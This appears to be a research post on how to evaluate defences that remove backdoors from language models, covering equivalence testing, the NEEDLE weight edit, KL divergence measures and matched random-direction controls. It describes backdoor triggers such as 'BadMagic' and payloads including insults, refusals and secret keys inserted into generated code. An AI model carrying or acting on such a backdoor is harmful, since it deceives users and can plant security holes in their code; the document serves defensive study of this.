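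An equivalence test assumes a meaningful loss until the data rule it out. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and claims parity only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. With a margin of 5 points, 256 separate prompts per group are too few. Even if both groups scored exactly 70%, the interval would still include a loss of 8 points. It takes about 650 prompts per group to narrow the interval to 5 points either way, and about 1,300 to have an 80% chance of passing when the two models are equally good.

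The experimenter has to set the margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they could choose one large enough to allow the observed loss. The margin should depend on what the model is for. A five-point loss may be tolerable in a chatbot that gives cooking advice, but not in one that checks prescriptions.

The test needs far fewer prompts if the experimenter uses each one twice, with and without the trigger, instead of using different prompts for the two groups. This pairing removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others, so only the pairs in which the verdict changes contribute to the standard error. Suppose that, of 256 pairs, 13 have a good answer only without the trigger, 13 have one only with it, and the other 230 get the same verdict both times. The standard error is √26 / 256, or about 0.020, and the interval is about 4 points either way. This result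 would meet the 5-point margin, and matching its precision without pairing would take more than 1,000 prompts per group. The gain depends on how often the verdicts agree. If the two answers to a prompt were no more alike than answers to different prompts, the verdicts would differ in about 108 of the pairs and pairing would not improve precision.

The judge's mistakes matter more here than they did for the LessWrong results. Random errors shrink the measured difference between triggered and clean prompts, so a careless judge makes a test of parity easier to pass. For example, if a judge mislabels 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 9.

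The ASR is still needed when a model passes the test, because a payload that survives on 3% of triggered prompts fits within a 5-point margin. If the payload is a refusal, few users will notice, but if it is a security hole in generated code, 3% may be enough for an attacker.

### NEEDLE and the missing measurement

NEEDLE, the weight-editing method of Kim and colleagues, is intended to make a model respond to triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent. It assumes the defender already knows the trigger, and it starts from the backdoor direction b at each layer. Simply removing b from the weights worked fairly well against an insult backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, with an ASR of 5.5%, but it increased the share of harmful responses to harmful requests by 14 percentage points because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse such requests.

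NEEDLE therefore protects refusal while it removes the backdoor. From 100 pairs of refused and compliant responses to harmful requests, it estimates four refusal directions, R. It then takes out of b whatever lies within R, which leaves a vector u, and edits each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

After this edit, the output of W′ has no component along b. Its components along the four refusal directions do not change, because u is at right angles to all of them. The method edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Since each edit changes the input to later layers, the method also fits a small correction at every layer to move the refusal components back towards their original values. On the same Gemma model, this lowered the ASR to 3% and limited the rise in harmful responses to 5.8 points.

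Across six backdoors per model, NEEDLE reduced the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. It did best on the secret-key payload, with an ASR of 0% in all four cases, and worst on refusals, where the models still refused up to 15.5% of triggered prompts. General benchmark scores fell on average by less than 1% of their original value on both models. Some individual scores changed more. For example, IFEval fell from 74.1 to 69.7 on one of the Qwen models.

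Kim and colleagues also measured how far each treatment shifted the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts, using the KL divergence. At one position in a response, with v running over all the tokens in the vocabulary, it is

KL = Σ p_θ(v) × log( p_θ(v) / p_θ′(v) )

where p_θ and p_θ′ are the probabilities before and after treatment. It is zero when the two models agree completely. NEEDLE averaged 0.03 per token on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, while the four other defences they tested averaged between 0.38 and 0.73.

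All of these results on ability and KL concern clean prompts. The appendix describes seven capability benchmarks and a set of 749 harmful requests, but doesn't mention inserting the trigger in any of them. In the two-by-two design, Kim and colleagues have measured the clean row thoroughly, while the LessWrong post has the triggered row for its vector but lacks one entry in the clean row. For NEEDLE's triggered prompts, we know that the secret key is gone, but not whether the code the model now writes is any good.

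The experimenters should be able to test this easily by rerunning the same benchmarks with the trigger added to each question. HumanEval would be a natural choice for the secret-key models, since it checks whether generated code works. But it has only 164 problems, so at a success rate of around 60%, an unpaired comparison of triggered and clean scores would be uncertain by more than 10 percentage points either way. Comparing the two results on each problem and adding the 500 problems from MBPP would reduce that uncertainty considerably.

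The closest evidence of parity between triggered and clean prompts is a plot of activations in Gemma's later layers for a refusal backdoor. Before the edit, the two kinds of prompt form separate groups along the backdoor direction, and afterwards they overlap. This is encouraging, but the overlap is mainly along the direction that NEEDLE was designed to erase. In a similar plot for an insult backdoor, the triggered activations still differ somewhat from the clean ones in their refusal components.

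### Why a KL measured on triggered prompts does not help

Kim and colleagues do report a KL divergence for triggered prompts, which might seem to fill the gap. But they measure it from the backdoored model's response to the same triggered prompt, and that response contains the payload. A successful repair should move the model far away from it. The results for the Gemma model with the Sleeper trigger and the secret key show the problem:

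| Treatment | ASR | KL on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 95% | 0.04 |
| CROW | 0% | 0.18 |
| NEEDLE | 0% | 0.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning has the lowest KL because it barely changed the backdoor. Kim and colleagues note that a lower KL does not imply better removal.

A high KL doesn't prove repair either, because it shows only that the payload has become unlikely, not what the model produces instead. Where the backdoored model gives the next payload token a probability near 1, the KL is roughly the negative logarithm of the treated model's probability for that token. On Qwen with the Sleeper trigger and the insult, NEEDLE scored 13.4 per token, so the treated model typically gave each token of the insult a probability of about 1 in 650,000. A ruined model that gave equal probability to each of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would score about 11.9.

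The figures are also hard to compare between payloads. An insult makes up the whole response, while the secret key is one line in a page of mostly ordinary code, so the average dilutes the key's effect. Both models also receive the backdoored model's response up to each position instead of writing their own. The measure can therefore show whether a treated model would continue a payload, rather than whether it would start one.

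On the same Gemma model, CROW's KL was also 0.18 on clean prompts, so the lines containing the key added almost nothing to the average. If CROW changed the ordinary code by similar amounts in both cases, the treated model must still have assigned the key a high probability given the preceding text, even though it never produced the key by itself. NEEDLE's KL rose from 0.02 on clean prompts to 0.75 on triggered ones, which suggests that it made the key unlikely even given that text.

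A KL divergence that matched the stated goal would compare the backdoored model on the clean prompt with the treated model on the triggered one. Both models would receive the same normal answer y, one token at a time:

KL between p_θ( · | x, y so far) and p_θ′( · | τ(x), y so far)

A low value here would be a good sign, and the 0.03 and 0.11 from clean prompts would suggest what counts as low. Kim and colleagues already prepare such pairs for their refusal backdoors. To estimate the direction, they feed the model's normal answer back after the triggered prompt. This measure could still miss a failure at the very start of an answer, because a model that opens with "I am sorry" on its own may continue a good answer well once someone supplies the first line.

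## What does steering along a random direction show?

When a treated model answers a triggered prompt well, the trigger no longer decides that response, but a similar disturbance in any direction might have suppressed the payload as much. An experimenter can test this null hypothesis by repeating the intervention along random directions. If the payload becomes just as rare, the original result is no evidence that the chosen direction carries the backdoor.

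### Drawing a fair control

For a model whose activations have d entries, one draws d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero) and divides the resulting vector g by its length:

r̂ = g / ‖g‖

Drawing each coordinate of the vector independently from a standard normal distribution makes every direction equally likely. Drawing the coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1 would fill a cube and favour directions towards its corners, where the cube extends furthest from its centre.

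In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction r̂ will be almost perpendicular to the backdoor direction. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.02 if d is 2,500. Ablating r̂ therefore leaves almost all of the backdoor direction intact. If the payload disappears anyway, the model's sensitivity to disturbance explains this better than removal of the backdoor does.

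The random-direction control must differ from the real intervention only in direction. It must use the same layers, token positions, prompts, decoding method, and scoring of both payload and answer quality, and the total size of the disturbance must match too. If the real intervention subtracts one vector at 20 layers, the control should also use one vector throughout. Ignoring what the layers do in between, subtracting the same vector 20 times shifts the activations 20 times as far as subtracting it once. Twenty independent random vectors of the same length partly cancel, so together they shift the activations only about √20, or 4.5, times as far as one does.

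Any search also has to be the same for the backdoor vector and the random vectors. An experimenter who tries the backdoor vector at 30 layers and reports the best result should do the same for each random vector. Testing each random vector at only one layer would give the backdoor vector 30 times as many chances to do well by luck.

### How many directions are enough?

Suppose that the experimenter runs n random controls, and k of them do at least as well as the backdoor direction. The p-value is

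p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If the backdoor direction were no different from a random one, it would be equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 directions. Its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would be (k + 1)/(n + 1). A random direction that ties with the backdoor direction counts towards k.

With three controls, p cannot go below 1/4, or 0.25, however much the backdoor direction outperforms them. With ten, the number Yu and colleagues ran using vectors built from random attention heads, the minimum is 0.09. With twenty, the minimum is 0.048, but a single control that does as well as the backdoor direction raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. With 99, four controls can match the backdoor direction and p is still 0.05.

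Testing more prompts gives a more precise attack success rate (ASR) for each direction, but learning what random directions do in general requires drawing more of them. A low p-value also doesn't show that the difference is large. With enough controls, a direction that comes first by one percentage point gets the same low p-value as one that comes first by fifty. An experimenter should therefore also report how much of the measured effect the controls reproduce.

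### Three controls for the refusal direction

Kim and colleagues ran random controls on a Gemma-3-4B and a Qwen3-4B model, both backdoored to respond to the trigger "BadMagic" with an insult. They tested the refusal direction, not the backdoor direction, to confirm that the directions NEEDLE protects affect refusal.

They took 128 harmful requests that each model had previously refused and ablated the refusal direction at one middle layer, at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token. Each control took the same amount out of the activation, but along a random direction at right angles to the refusal directions. A classifier called WildGuard then counted the refusals. The figures are percentages of the 128 requests:

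| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 48.4 | 69.5 |
| Random control 1 | 72.7 | 86.7 |
| Random control 2 | 85.9 | 82.8 |
| Random control 3 | 92.2 | 85.2 |

On Gemma, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals by 60, from 122 to 62. The controls reduced them by 29, 12 and 4, which is on average 25% of that effect. On Qwen, the controls reproduced 42% of the effect. Someone who compared the ablated model only with the untreated one would have attributed the whole reduction to the refusal direction. Kim and colleagues say this is why they compare against the controls.

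The three Gemma controls reproduced between 7% and 48% of the effect, so if Kim and colleagues had drawn only one, their result would have depended heavily on which one they drew.

The refusal direction beat every control on both models, so p is 0.25 in each case, the lowest value possible with three controls. If the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution, a one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.05 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen, but three draws are far too few to check that assumption.

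Other results from the same experiment strengthen the case. Kim and colleagues also ablated three further refusal directions, then all four together, and separately added the main refusal direction while the models answered harmful requests they had previously complied with. This makes four interventions on each of two models, and in all eight comparisons the real directions had a larger effect than any of their three controls. That would be very unlikely if the directions were arbitrary, but we can't simply multiply the eight p-values, because the comparisons share models, prompts and some of the directions.

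Random disturbance also explained less of the effect when steering added refusals than when it removed them. Adding the refusal direction raised Gemma's refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% and Qwen's from 0.8% to 38.3%, while no control raised either model's rate above 9.4%. The controls reproduced 18% of the increase on Gemma and 15% on Qwen, compared with 25% and 42% of the decrease under ablation. Few disturbances make a model refuse by accident, whereas many things can stop it from refusing, including damage to the model.

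When Kim and colleagues ablated all four refusal directions, the corresponding controls had to remove more from the activations, and the controls' average effect on Gemma rose from 12 points to 25. So the share of an effect that random disturbance explains may change with the strength of the intervention. Kim and colleagues report only refusal rates for this experiment, so it is unclear whether models that stopped refusing under the controls complied with the requests or produced nonsense.

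### The control that NEEDLE lacks

None of these figures concerns the backdoor. Kim and colleagues' main claim is that removing the backdoor direction suppresses the payload, but they do not report the ASR after ablating a random direction instead.

Kim and colleagues compare the backdoor directions with a random direction using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which output tokens a vector in the residual stream makes more likely. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the top tokens for the backdoor direction included "stupid", "idiots" and "ignorant". For the secret-key backdoor, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with "Bad" and "MAGIC", which are pieces of the trigger. A random direction gave unrelated tokens such as "ratios", "Fruit" and "calculator". Kim and colleagues conclude that the direction they remove is specific to the attack.

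This is good evidence that the direction is related to the payload, but it doesn't show how removing something else would affect the attack success rate (ASR). Even if the direction is associated with insults, the payload may be so fragile that many other edits would also stop it.

Their comparison of token positions comes closer to the missing control. On Gemma, removing a direction estimated from the last prompt token left the ASR at 100%. That edit changed the same 23 layers as the successful one, so removing a direction from those layers is not enough by itself to stop the insult. On Qwen, however, removing a direction estimated from the same position reduced the ASR to 9%, and removing one estimated from the first response token reduced it to 26.5%. These directions may contain part of the backdoor, since Kim and colleagues also computed them from triggered and clean prompts. Without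 a comparison to random directions, we can't tell whether they worked for that reason or because Qwen's insult is easy to disrupt.

### Random directions that do almost nothing

A random direction can fail to affect a behaviour simply because it hardly disturbs the model. The refusal experiments of Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, show how this can happen. Their method rotates activations instead of adding or removing a vector. It takes the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane and turns it to an angle θ, leaving its length and everything outside the plane unchanged:

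h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

Here h_P is the part of h that lies in the plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Vu and Nguyen used the refusal direction as b₁ and chose b₂ to capture how that direction varies between layers. As they turned θ through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them, and then back to refusing.

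They then replaced both vectors with random ones. In five of the six models, rotating in this random plane had little or no effect on refusal. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, changed erratically from one angle to the next, and its responses were often incoherent or irrelevant. When they kept the refusal direction and replaced only b₂, control became weaker and less smooth in most models, though Qwen2.5-7B still responded well.

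The result for the five models is what we would expect if the refusal plane is special. But a random plane contains on average only 2/d of an activation's squared length, where d is the number of entries in the activation. With 2,500 entries, the part that rotates is about 3% as long as the whole activation, so even a half turn moves the activation by less than 6% of its length. The refusal plane probably contains much more of a harmful prompt's activation, and Vu and Nguyen describe no adjustment for this. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the refusal-plane rotation moving the activation further. A control that is too weak makes the method look better than it is, because the behaviour stays the same whether or not the direction matters.

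Qwen2.5-3B was fragile even under the real rotation, which lowered its benchmark scores between 160 and 280 degrees. In a model this fragile, a random control can suppress a behaviour by making the text incoherent.

People who train steering vectors had noticed something similar earlier. They compared vectors that clearly changed a model's answers with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors usually either changed nothing or only made the model rephrase its normal answer. One experimenter had the impression that no length works well for random vectors, since he never found a length at which they meaningfully changed the text.

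Rephrasing is harmless in an ordinary answer, but it can lower the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor whose payload is a fixed sentence. Steering along random directions would show this, because the ASR would fall there too. A payload that the model has learned very firmly might not change at all, in which case random steering would leave the ASR near 100%. An experimenter can't know in advance which will happen.

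Running twenty controls instead of three adds little computing time. With 200 prompts per control and at most 256 tokens per response, this comes to at most about a million tokens. Vu and Nguyen report that Qwen2.5-7B generated about 7,300 tokens per second with their steering switched on, so a million tokens would take under three minutes. Judging the quality of the 4,000 responses would take longer, but another model can do most of it.

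### Random directions that stop the payload

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports ASR figures for random directions in models that answer questions about images. The trigger is a pattern or distortion in the image, and the payload is the phrase "you have been hacked lol". The method changes activations only indirectly, by editing the weights, so the comparison with steering is loose, but the random directions serve the same purpose as a control.

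They start from ΔW, the difference between a model's weights after and before the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor. A few directions account for most of this change. Yang and colleagues took the top five and compared them with the top five from a model fine-tuned on clean data. Most of them matched closely, but one was nearly at right angles to everything in the clean set. They call this a hijacked direction and remove it:

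W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

The columns of D are the hijacked directions, usually just one. This brought the ASR to nearly zero for all six attacks they tried.

For the control, they removed the same number of directions, drawn at random from among the leading directions of ΔW, and repeated this with five random seeds. For five of the attacks, the results were:

| Attack | ASR after random removal (mean ± standard deviation, %) |
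|---|---|
| BadNet | 70.7 ± 39.2 |
| Blended | 58.5 ± 47.7 |
| WaNet | 60.2 ± 47.1 |
| TrojVLM | 60.0 ± 49.0 |
| VLOOD | 42.7 ± 35.4 |

Individual seeds ranged from 0% to 100%, although the averages make the hijacked direction look clearly better than a random one. The TrojVLM figures are exactly what three seeds with an ASR of 100% and two with an ASR of 0% would give. In that case, two of the five controls did as well as the hijacked direction, and p is (2 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.5. The results are also far from normally distributed, which is a reason to distrust the lower p-values for the refusal direction. An experimenter should report the result for every control, because an average ASR of 60% could mean that all five controls failed or that two succeeded completely.

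Removing a random direction can stop the attack because Yang and colleagues drew their random directions from the five-dimensional space that fine-tuning changed most. In five dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is about 1/√5, or 0.45, compared with 0.02 in 2,500 dimensions. Some draws will therefore have removed a good part of the hijacked direction. This makes the control much more demanding than an arbitrary direction would be, but also less clearly separate from the backdoor.

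Another of their experiments suggests a second explanation. When they kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of ΔW, the ASR was low, so the backdoor also depends on directions that the model uses for its ordinary task. Removing one of those could also stop the payload, but it might damage normal answers. The seeds that reached 0% may have disrupted the backdoor itself, something it relies on, or the model's ability to describe images at all, and a 0% ASR is consistent with all three.

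### Ranking by good answers

The remedy is to rank the directions by a score that broken text cannot win. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use such a score for refusal. A judge model decides whether each response shows the behaviour (M = 1 if it does, otherwise 0) and whether it is coherent (Q = 1 or 0). The score for ablation is the average over all responses of

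(1 − M) × Q

A response counts towards the score only if the behaviour is gone and the text is still coherent. When Wang and colleagues ablated three or five directions at once in Qwen2.5-3B, coherence began to decline and the score fell, although a simple count of refusals could have kept improving.

For a backdoor, a stricter score is the number of good answers to triggered prompts, which the previous section used. The choice of score can matter a lot. Suppose subtracting a backdoor direction reduces the ASR to 5% and produces good answers to 60 of 100 triggered prompts. Of 20 random controls, 17 leave the ASR above 90%. The other three reduce it to 0%, but they do so by turning the text into gibberish and produce no good answers.

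Three controls beat the backdoor direction on ASR, so p is 4/21, or 0.19, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the direction has no special effect. But no control produces nearly as many good answers as the backdoor direction, so ranking by good answers gives a p of 1/21, or 0.048.

If several of the random controls had also produced about 60 good answers, the model would have been repaired just as thoroughly, but the repair would not have depended on the backdoor direction. The backdoor would have been fragile enough for an arbitrary push to undo it. The same may be true of the good answers that steering restored on Llama-2-7B in the LessWrong post, since nobody has counted good answers under random vectors there.

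Even a very low p-value would not show that the experimenter had found the only direction that works. Wang and colleagues extracted refusal directions by three statistical methods and found that distinct directions could control refusal of harmful requests about equally well. A random baseline can show that a direction does better than an arbitrary one, but many other directions might also do better, including some that carry only part of the backdoor.

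## How should the control be matched in size?

When the treatment subtracts a vector, it moves every activation by the same distance. To match its size, the control only needs to subtract a random vector of the same length with the same α.

Directional ablation is harder to match because it moves h by the size of v̂ · h, which may be large for the backdoor direction but is close to zero for nearly all random ones. An experimenter who simply replaces v̂ with a random unit vector will compare a strong intervention with a very weak one.

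### How little a random ablation removes

Take any d unit vectors at right angles to one another, where d is the number of entries in h. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of h along them add up to the squared length of h. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so on average it gets an equal share of that total:

average of (r̂ · h)² = ‖h‖² / d

If an activation has length 100 and 4,096 entries, its squared component along a random direction averages 10,000/4,096, or about 2.4. Ablating a random direction therefore typically moves the activation by the square root of that, about 1.6 units. If the activation's component along the backdoor direction is 30 units, ablating that direction moves the activation about 19 times as far.

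*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this gap for directions that represent 17 concepts in 29 language models. The outcome was the distance between the average activations for sentences that express a concept and sentences that don't, relative to how widely the activations scatter. Ablating the concept's own direction reduced this distance by 66.3% on average, while ablating a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The first figure is over 900 times the second, but Henry does not treat the ratio as an effect size. The reduction from a random direction is about what the 1/d rule predicts, so the ratio would roughly double in a model twice as wide, even if the concepts depended no more on their directions.

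An ablation this weak can still change the text. In an experiment from *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a behaviour appeared in 21 of 50 responses on one half of the test items and 23 of 50 on the other. Ablating the direction fitted to the behaviour at every layer reduced the counts to 9 and 5. Ablating a random unit direction gave counts of 19 and 23, but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the responses. Changed wording is weak evidence that the control was strong enough, because a tiny change in the activations can alter which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

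### Taking out the same amount

In their refusal experiments, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the same amount at each token as the real ablation would, but along a random direction:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h) r̂

Suppose v̂ is the direction under test and h is the activation. If v̂ · h is 30, the real ablation and the control both move the activation by 30 units. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a similar control for steering, which moves the activation at each position in a random direction by the same magnitude as the real intervention.

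The real ablation sets the component along v̂ to zero, which is the clean prompts' average if the experimenter has already removed the clean average from v̂. The matched control is not really an ablation, because it starts with about 1.6 units along r̂ and subtracts 30, leaving the activation far outside its usual range in that direction. The real ablation also shortens an activation of length 100 to about 95, while the control typically lengthens it to about 104. Both turn it by about 17 degrees, which probably matters more than the change in length, since most models rescale activations before a layer uses them. Even so, the control may do more damage than the real ablation, although the two pushes are equally large. If so, it would suppress more payloads by accident, which would make it harder for the real ablation to beat.

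The sizes match only while both runs have the same input. The two pushes affect later layers differently, and the runs soon produce different tokens. The model then processes different text in each run, so v̂ · h differs too, as Kim and colleagues point out.

With a backdoor, the difference could be systematic. If the real ablation works, the model writes a normal answer, on which the backdoor direction may be weak. If the control fails, the model writes the payload, on which the direction is strong, so the control keeps removing large amounts. An experimenter can check for this by feeding the same fixed response through both versions and comparing the sizes. The experimenter could also record the amounts from the real run and reuse them in the control, but they would no longer suit the text the control produces.

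### Several layers, or the weights

Kim and colleagues ran these controls at only one layer. Using the same rule at several layers can make the control far too strong, because the real ablation at one layer leaves less to remove at the next, while the control does not.

Suppose the activation has a component of 30 units along the backdoor direction at the first of five edited layers, and each later layer adds another 5. The real ablation removes 30 units and then 5 at each of the other four layers, or 50 in total. The control doesn't remove this component, so if each push matches the component's current size, the pushes along r̂ are 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 units. They total 200, twice the length of the activation in the earlier example. Such a control would probably damage the model badly, and ablating almost any backdoor direction would preserve more good answers. The experimenter should instead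 run the real ablation on some fixed text, record how much it removes at each layer, and use those amounts for the control's pushes.

Weight edits are easier in this respect. To stop a matrix W from writing along a unit direction b, one subtracts b(bᵀW) from it. The matched control subtracts the same amounts along r̂:

W′ = W − r̂ (bᵀW)

For any input, this control removes as much from the matrix's output as the real edit does, and it changes the weights by the same total amount. The control no longer grows from layer to layer, because bᵀW includes only what this matrix writes, not what earlier layers left in the residual stream.

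NEEDLE, the weight edit of Kim and colleagues, needs a larger control than plain removal does. It makes its change along u, the part of b outside the refusal directions, so it has to change the weights 1/‖u‖ times as much. For the refusal payloads on Qwen, the cosine between b and the space of refusal directions averaged 0.86 over the edited layers. This makes the length of u about √(1 − 0.86²), or 0.51, and the edit about twice as large as plain removal. For the secret-key payloads, the cosine was 0.17 and the difference is under 2%. A fair control would use these sizes in the same 23 layers and repeat NEEDLE's refusal correction after each one. Gemma rescales part of each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so equal changes to its weights may not have equal effects on the activations. On Gemma, the experimenter should therefore measure the change in the activations as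 well.

### Equal distance is not equal disruption

Even a control that moves the activations exactly as far as the treatment may disturb the model much less. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how unevenly models respond to different directions. They built steering vectors for four behaviours, such as refusal and positive sentiment, at three layers in each of three models, which makes 36 cases. Their loss L was the negative logarithm of the probability of a token that opens the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. When a steering vector v changes by a small amount x,

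L(v + x) ≈ L(v) + g · x + ½ xᵀHx

The vector g is the slope of the loss, and the matrix H describes its curvature. A step of a given length changes the loss through curvature much more along a sharp direction (an eigenvector of H with a large eigenvalue) than along a flat one. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs, ranged from 50 to 3,727. Because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance, a step along the flattest direction would need to be 7 to 61 times as long as one along the sharpest to have an equally large effect through this term.

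The 15 sharpest directions made up only 1–5% of the squared length of the steering vectors. In one case on Llama-3.1-8B, they made up 2.6%. Removing them left a vector almost identical to the original in length (98.7%) and direction (cosine 0.987), but the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models fell from about 19 per token to between a quarter and a third of that. This steering was very strong, and the contrast may be smaller at the levels of Kim and colleagues' defences, whose KL divergence averaged between 0.03 and 0.73 on clean prompts.

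On average, only 15/4,096 (about 0.4%) of a random direction's squared length lies in the space of the 15 sharpest directions. The steering vectors had several times that share. A random vector of the same length is therefore likely to disturb the output less than a steering vector, which would make the steering vector look more specific than it is.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, get round this by giving each control the length that produces the same KL divergence. For a small push of size c along a unit direction v,

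KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction. Matching the length fixes c, but vᵀFv can still differ between the treatment and the control. If it is four times as large for the steering vector as for a random direction, the random vector must be twice as long to cause the same KL. F also has the same form as the part of H that Azizi and colleagues say usually dominates, so a short push along most of the directions they found to be sharp should cause a large KL.

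### Directions that the activations already use

Another weakness of ordinary random directions is that they ignore how the model's activations vary. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. This complicated some earlier work on GPT-2 with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its rewritten version changed the output more than moving it the same distance in a random direction, so the rewriting errors seemed unusually harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then compared these errors with a better baseline, and they no longer stood out.

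To make a control that follows the activations' own covariance, one can record the activations h₁ to hₙ on ordinary prompts, draw a standard normal number zᵢ for each, and compute

g = z₁(h₁ − h̄) + z₂(h₂ − h̄) + … + zₙ(hₙ − h̄)

where h̄ is their average. The result points mostly along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the experimenter then rescales it as before. An earlier baseline had instead drawn a random target with the right mean and covariance and moved the current activation towards it. Lee and Heimersheim saw that this direction contains the current activation with a minus sign, so part of the supposedly random push just shrinks the activation.

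Luo and colleagues tried a simpler version, random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations varied most. Their steering vector was meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. They compared it with 320 mixtures and 320 ordinary random controls, all with a KL of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. The steering vector raised their score, a difference between the logits of two answers, by 4.23. The ordinary controls raised it by 1.12 on average, and 95% of them raised it by less than 2.35, compared with 3.84 for the mixtures. No control of either kind matched the steering vector, but the strongest mixtures came much closer than the strongest ordinary controls. One reason is that some mixtures pointed partly along the steering vector. About 8% had a cosine above 0.5 with it, while no ordinary control did.

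A control matched on covariance still needs to be matched on KL. Azizi and colleagues found that the 15 directions of greatest variance overlapped with the 15 sharpest directions about as little as two random sets would. A control can therefore follow the activations' variation closely and still change the model's output much less than the treatment does.

### Three controls at 109 settings

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared steering vectors with controls matched in three different ways. The study covers seven ordinary behaviours, none of them a backdoor, in four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. The behaviours include refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each steering vector was the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. The model had to choose between two answers,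 and the gain was the average change, in the intended direction, in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on separate data, limiting how much three multiple-choice scores could fall, and then kept both fixed. This gave 109 distinct settings, and at each one Raj drew 20 vectors for every type of control.

The norm-matched controls were random vectors rescaled to the length of the steering vector and applied with the same α. If they had produced similar gains, the size of the shift in activations would have been enough to explain the effect.

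The label-shuffled controls used the same examples as the steering vector. For each pair of answers, Raj swapped the labels with probability one half, averaged the differences as before, and rescaled the result to the steering vector's length. These controls test whether the prompts, the formatting or the averaging procedure would produce an effective vector even without the correct labels.

For the KL-matched controls, Raj measured how far the steering vector shifted the model's next-token probabilities, in KL divergence, on 48 prompts, eight for each of the six other behaviours. Raj then set the strength of each random vector so that its KL was within 10% of the steering vector's. The strength had the same sign as the steering vector's, and Raj used no test examples of the target behaviour to set it. These controls test whether any equally disruptive vector would have had the same effect.

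The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, or 12.4 percentage points. Combining the figures for the four models gives these results for the controls:

| Control | Average gain | Settings where steering exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| KL-matched | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they seem. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, and small pushes in opposite directions have roughly opposite effects on the gain. The controls can therefore average near zero even if each has a sizeable effect.

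The last column is more informative. It shows that the norm-matched controls were the easiest to beat and the label-shuffled controls were the hardest, especially on Llama 3.1, where steering exceeded the label-shuffled controls' 97.5th percentile at only 17 of 32 settings. Raj calls these comparisons descriptive because, with 20 draws, that percentile depends on the two largest values.

The cancellation would not happen with a backdoor's ASR. If the payload appears on nearly 100% of triggered prompts, a random push can only lower the rate, and so can its opposite. Controls that left the average ASR almost unchanged would therefore be stronger evidence than Raj's averages near zero.

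Raj matched the KL in 94.7% of attempts. The success rate was above 99% on three of the models but 82% on Mistral. If the failed directions changed the model's output too little to reach the target KL at any strength in the search, the remaining ones would have a stronger effect than typical random directions. An experimenter should report how many directions failed and whether they fell short of the target or overshot it.

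The steering beat all three controls but still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 10 percentage points on average, even with the loss in each multiple-choice score limited to three points.

### When shuffled labels give the vector back

Label-shuffled controls can partly duplicate the steering vector, a flaw that matters particularly for backdoors. Luo and colleagues also tested 320 of these controls on Qwen3-14B, and 25.3% of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector. The four that had a larger effect than the steering vector all had cosines above 0.80 with it.

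Shuffling reverses some of the differences between pairs, but a reversed difference still lies along the same line. If all the differences point roughly the same way, their shuffled average lies near that line too, and rescaling restores its length. With dᵢ for the difference in pair i and u for the unit vector along the unshuffled average, the typical size of the cosine is about

A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

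The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so adding more pairs does not solve the problem. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the observed spread of 0.58.

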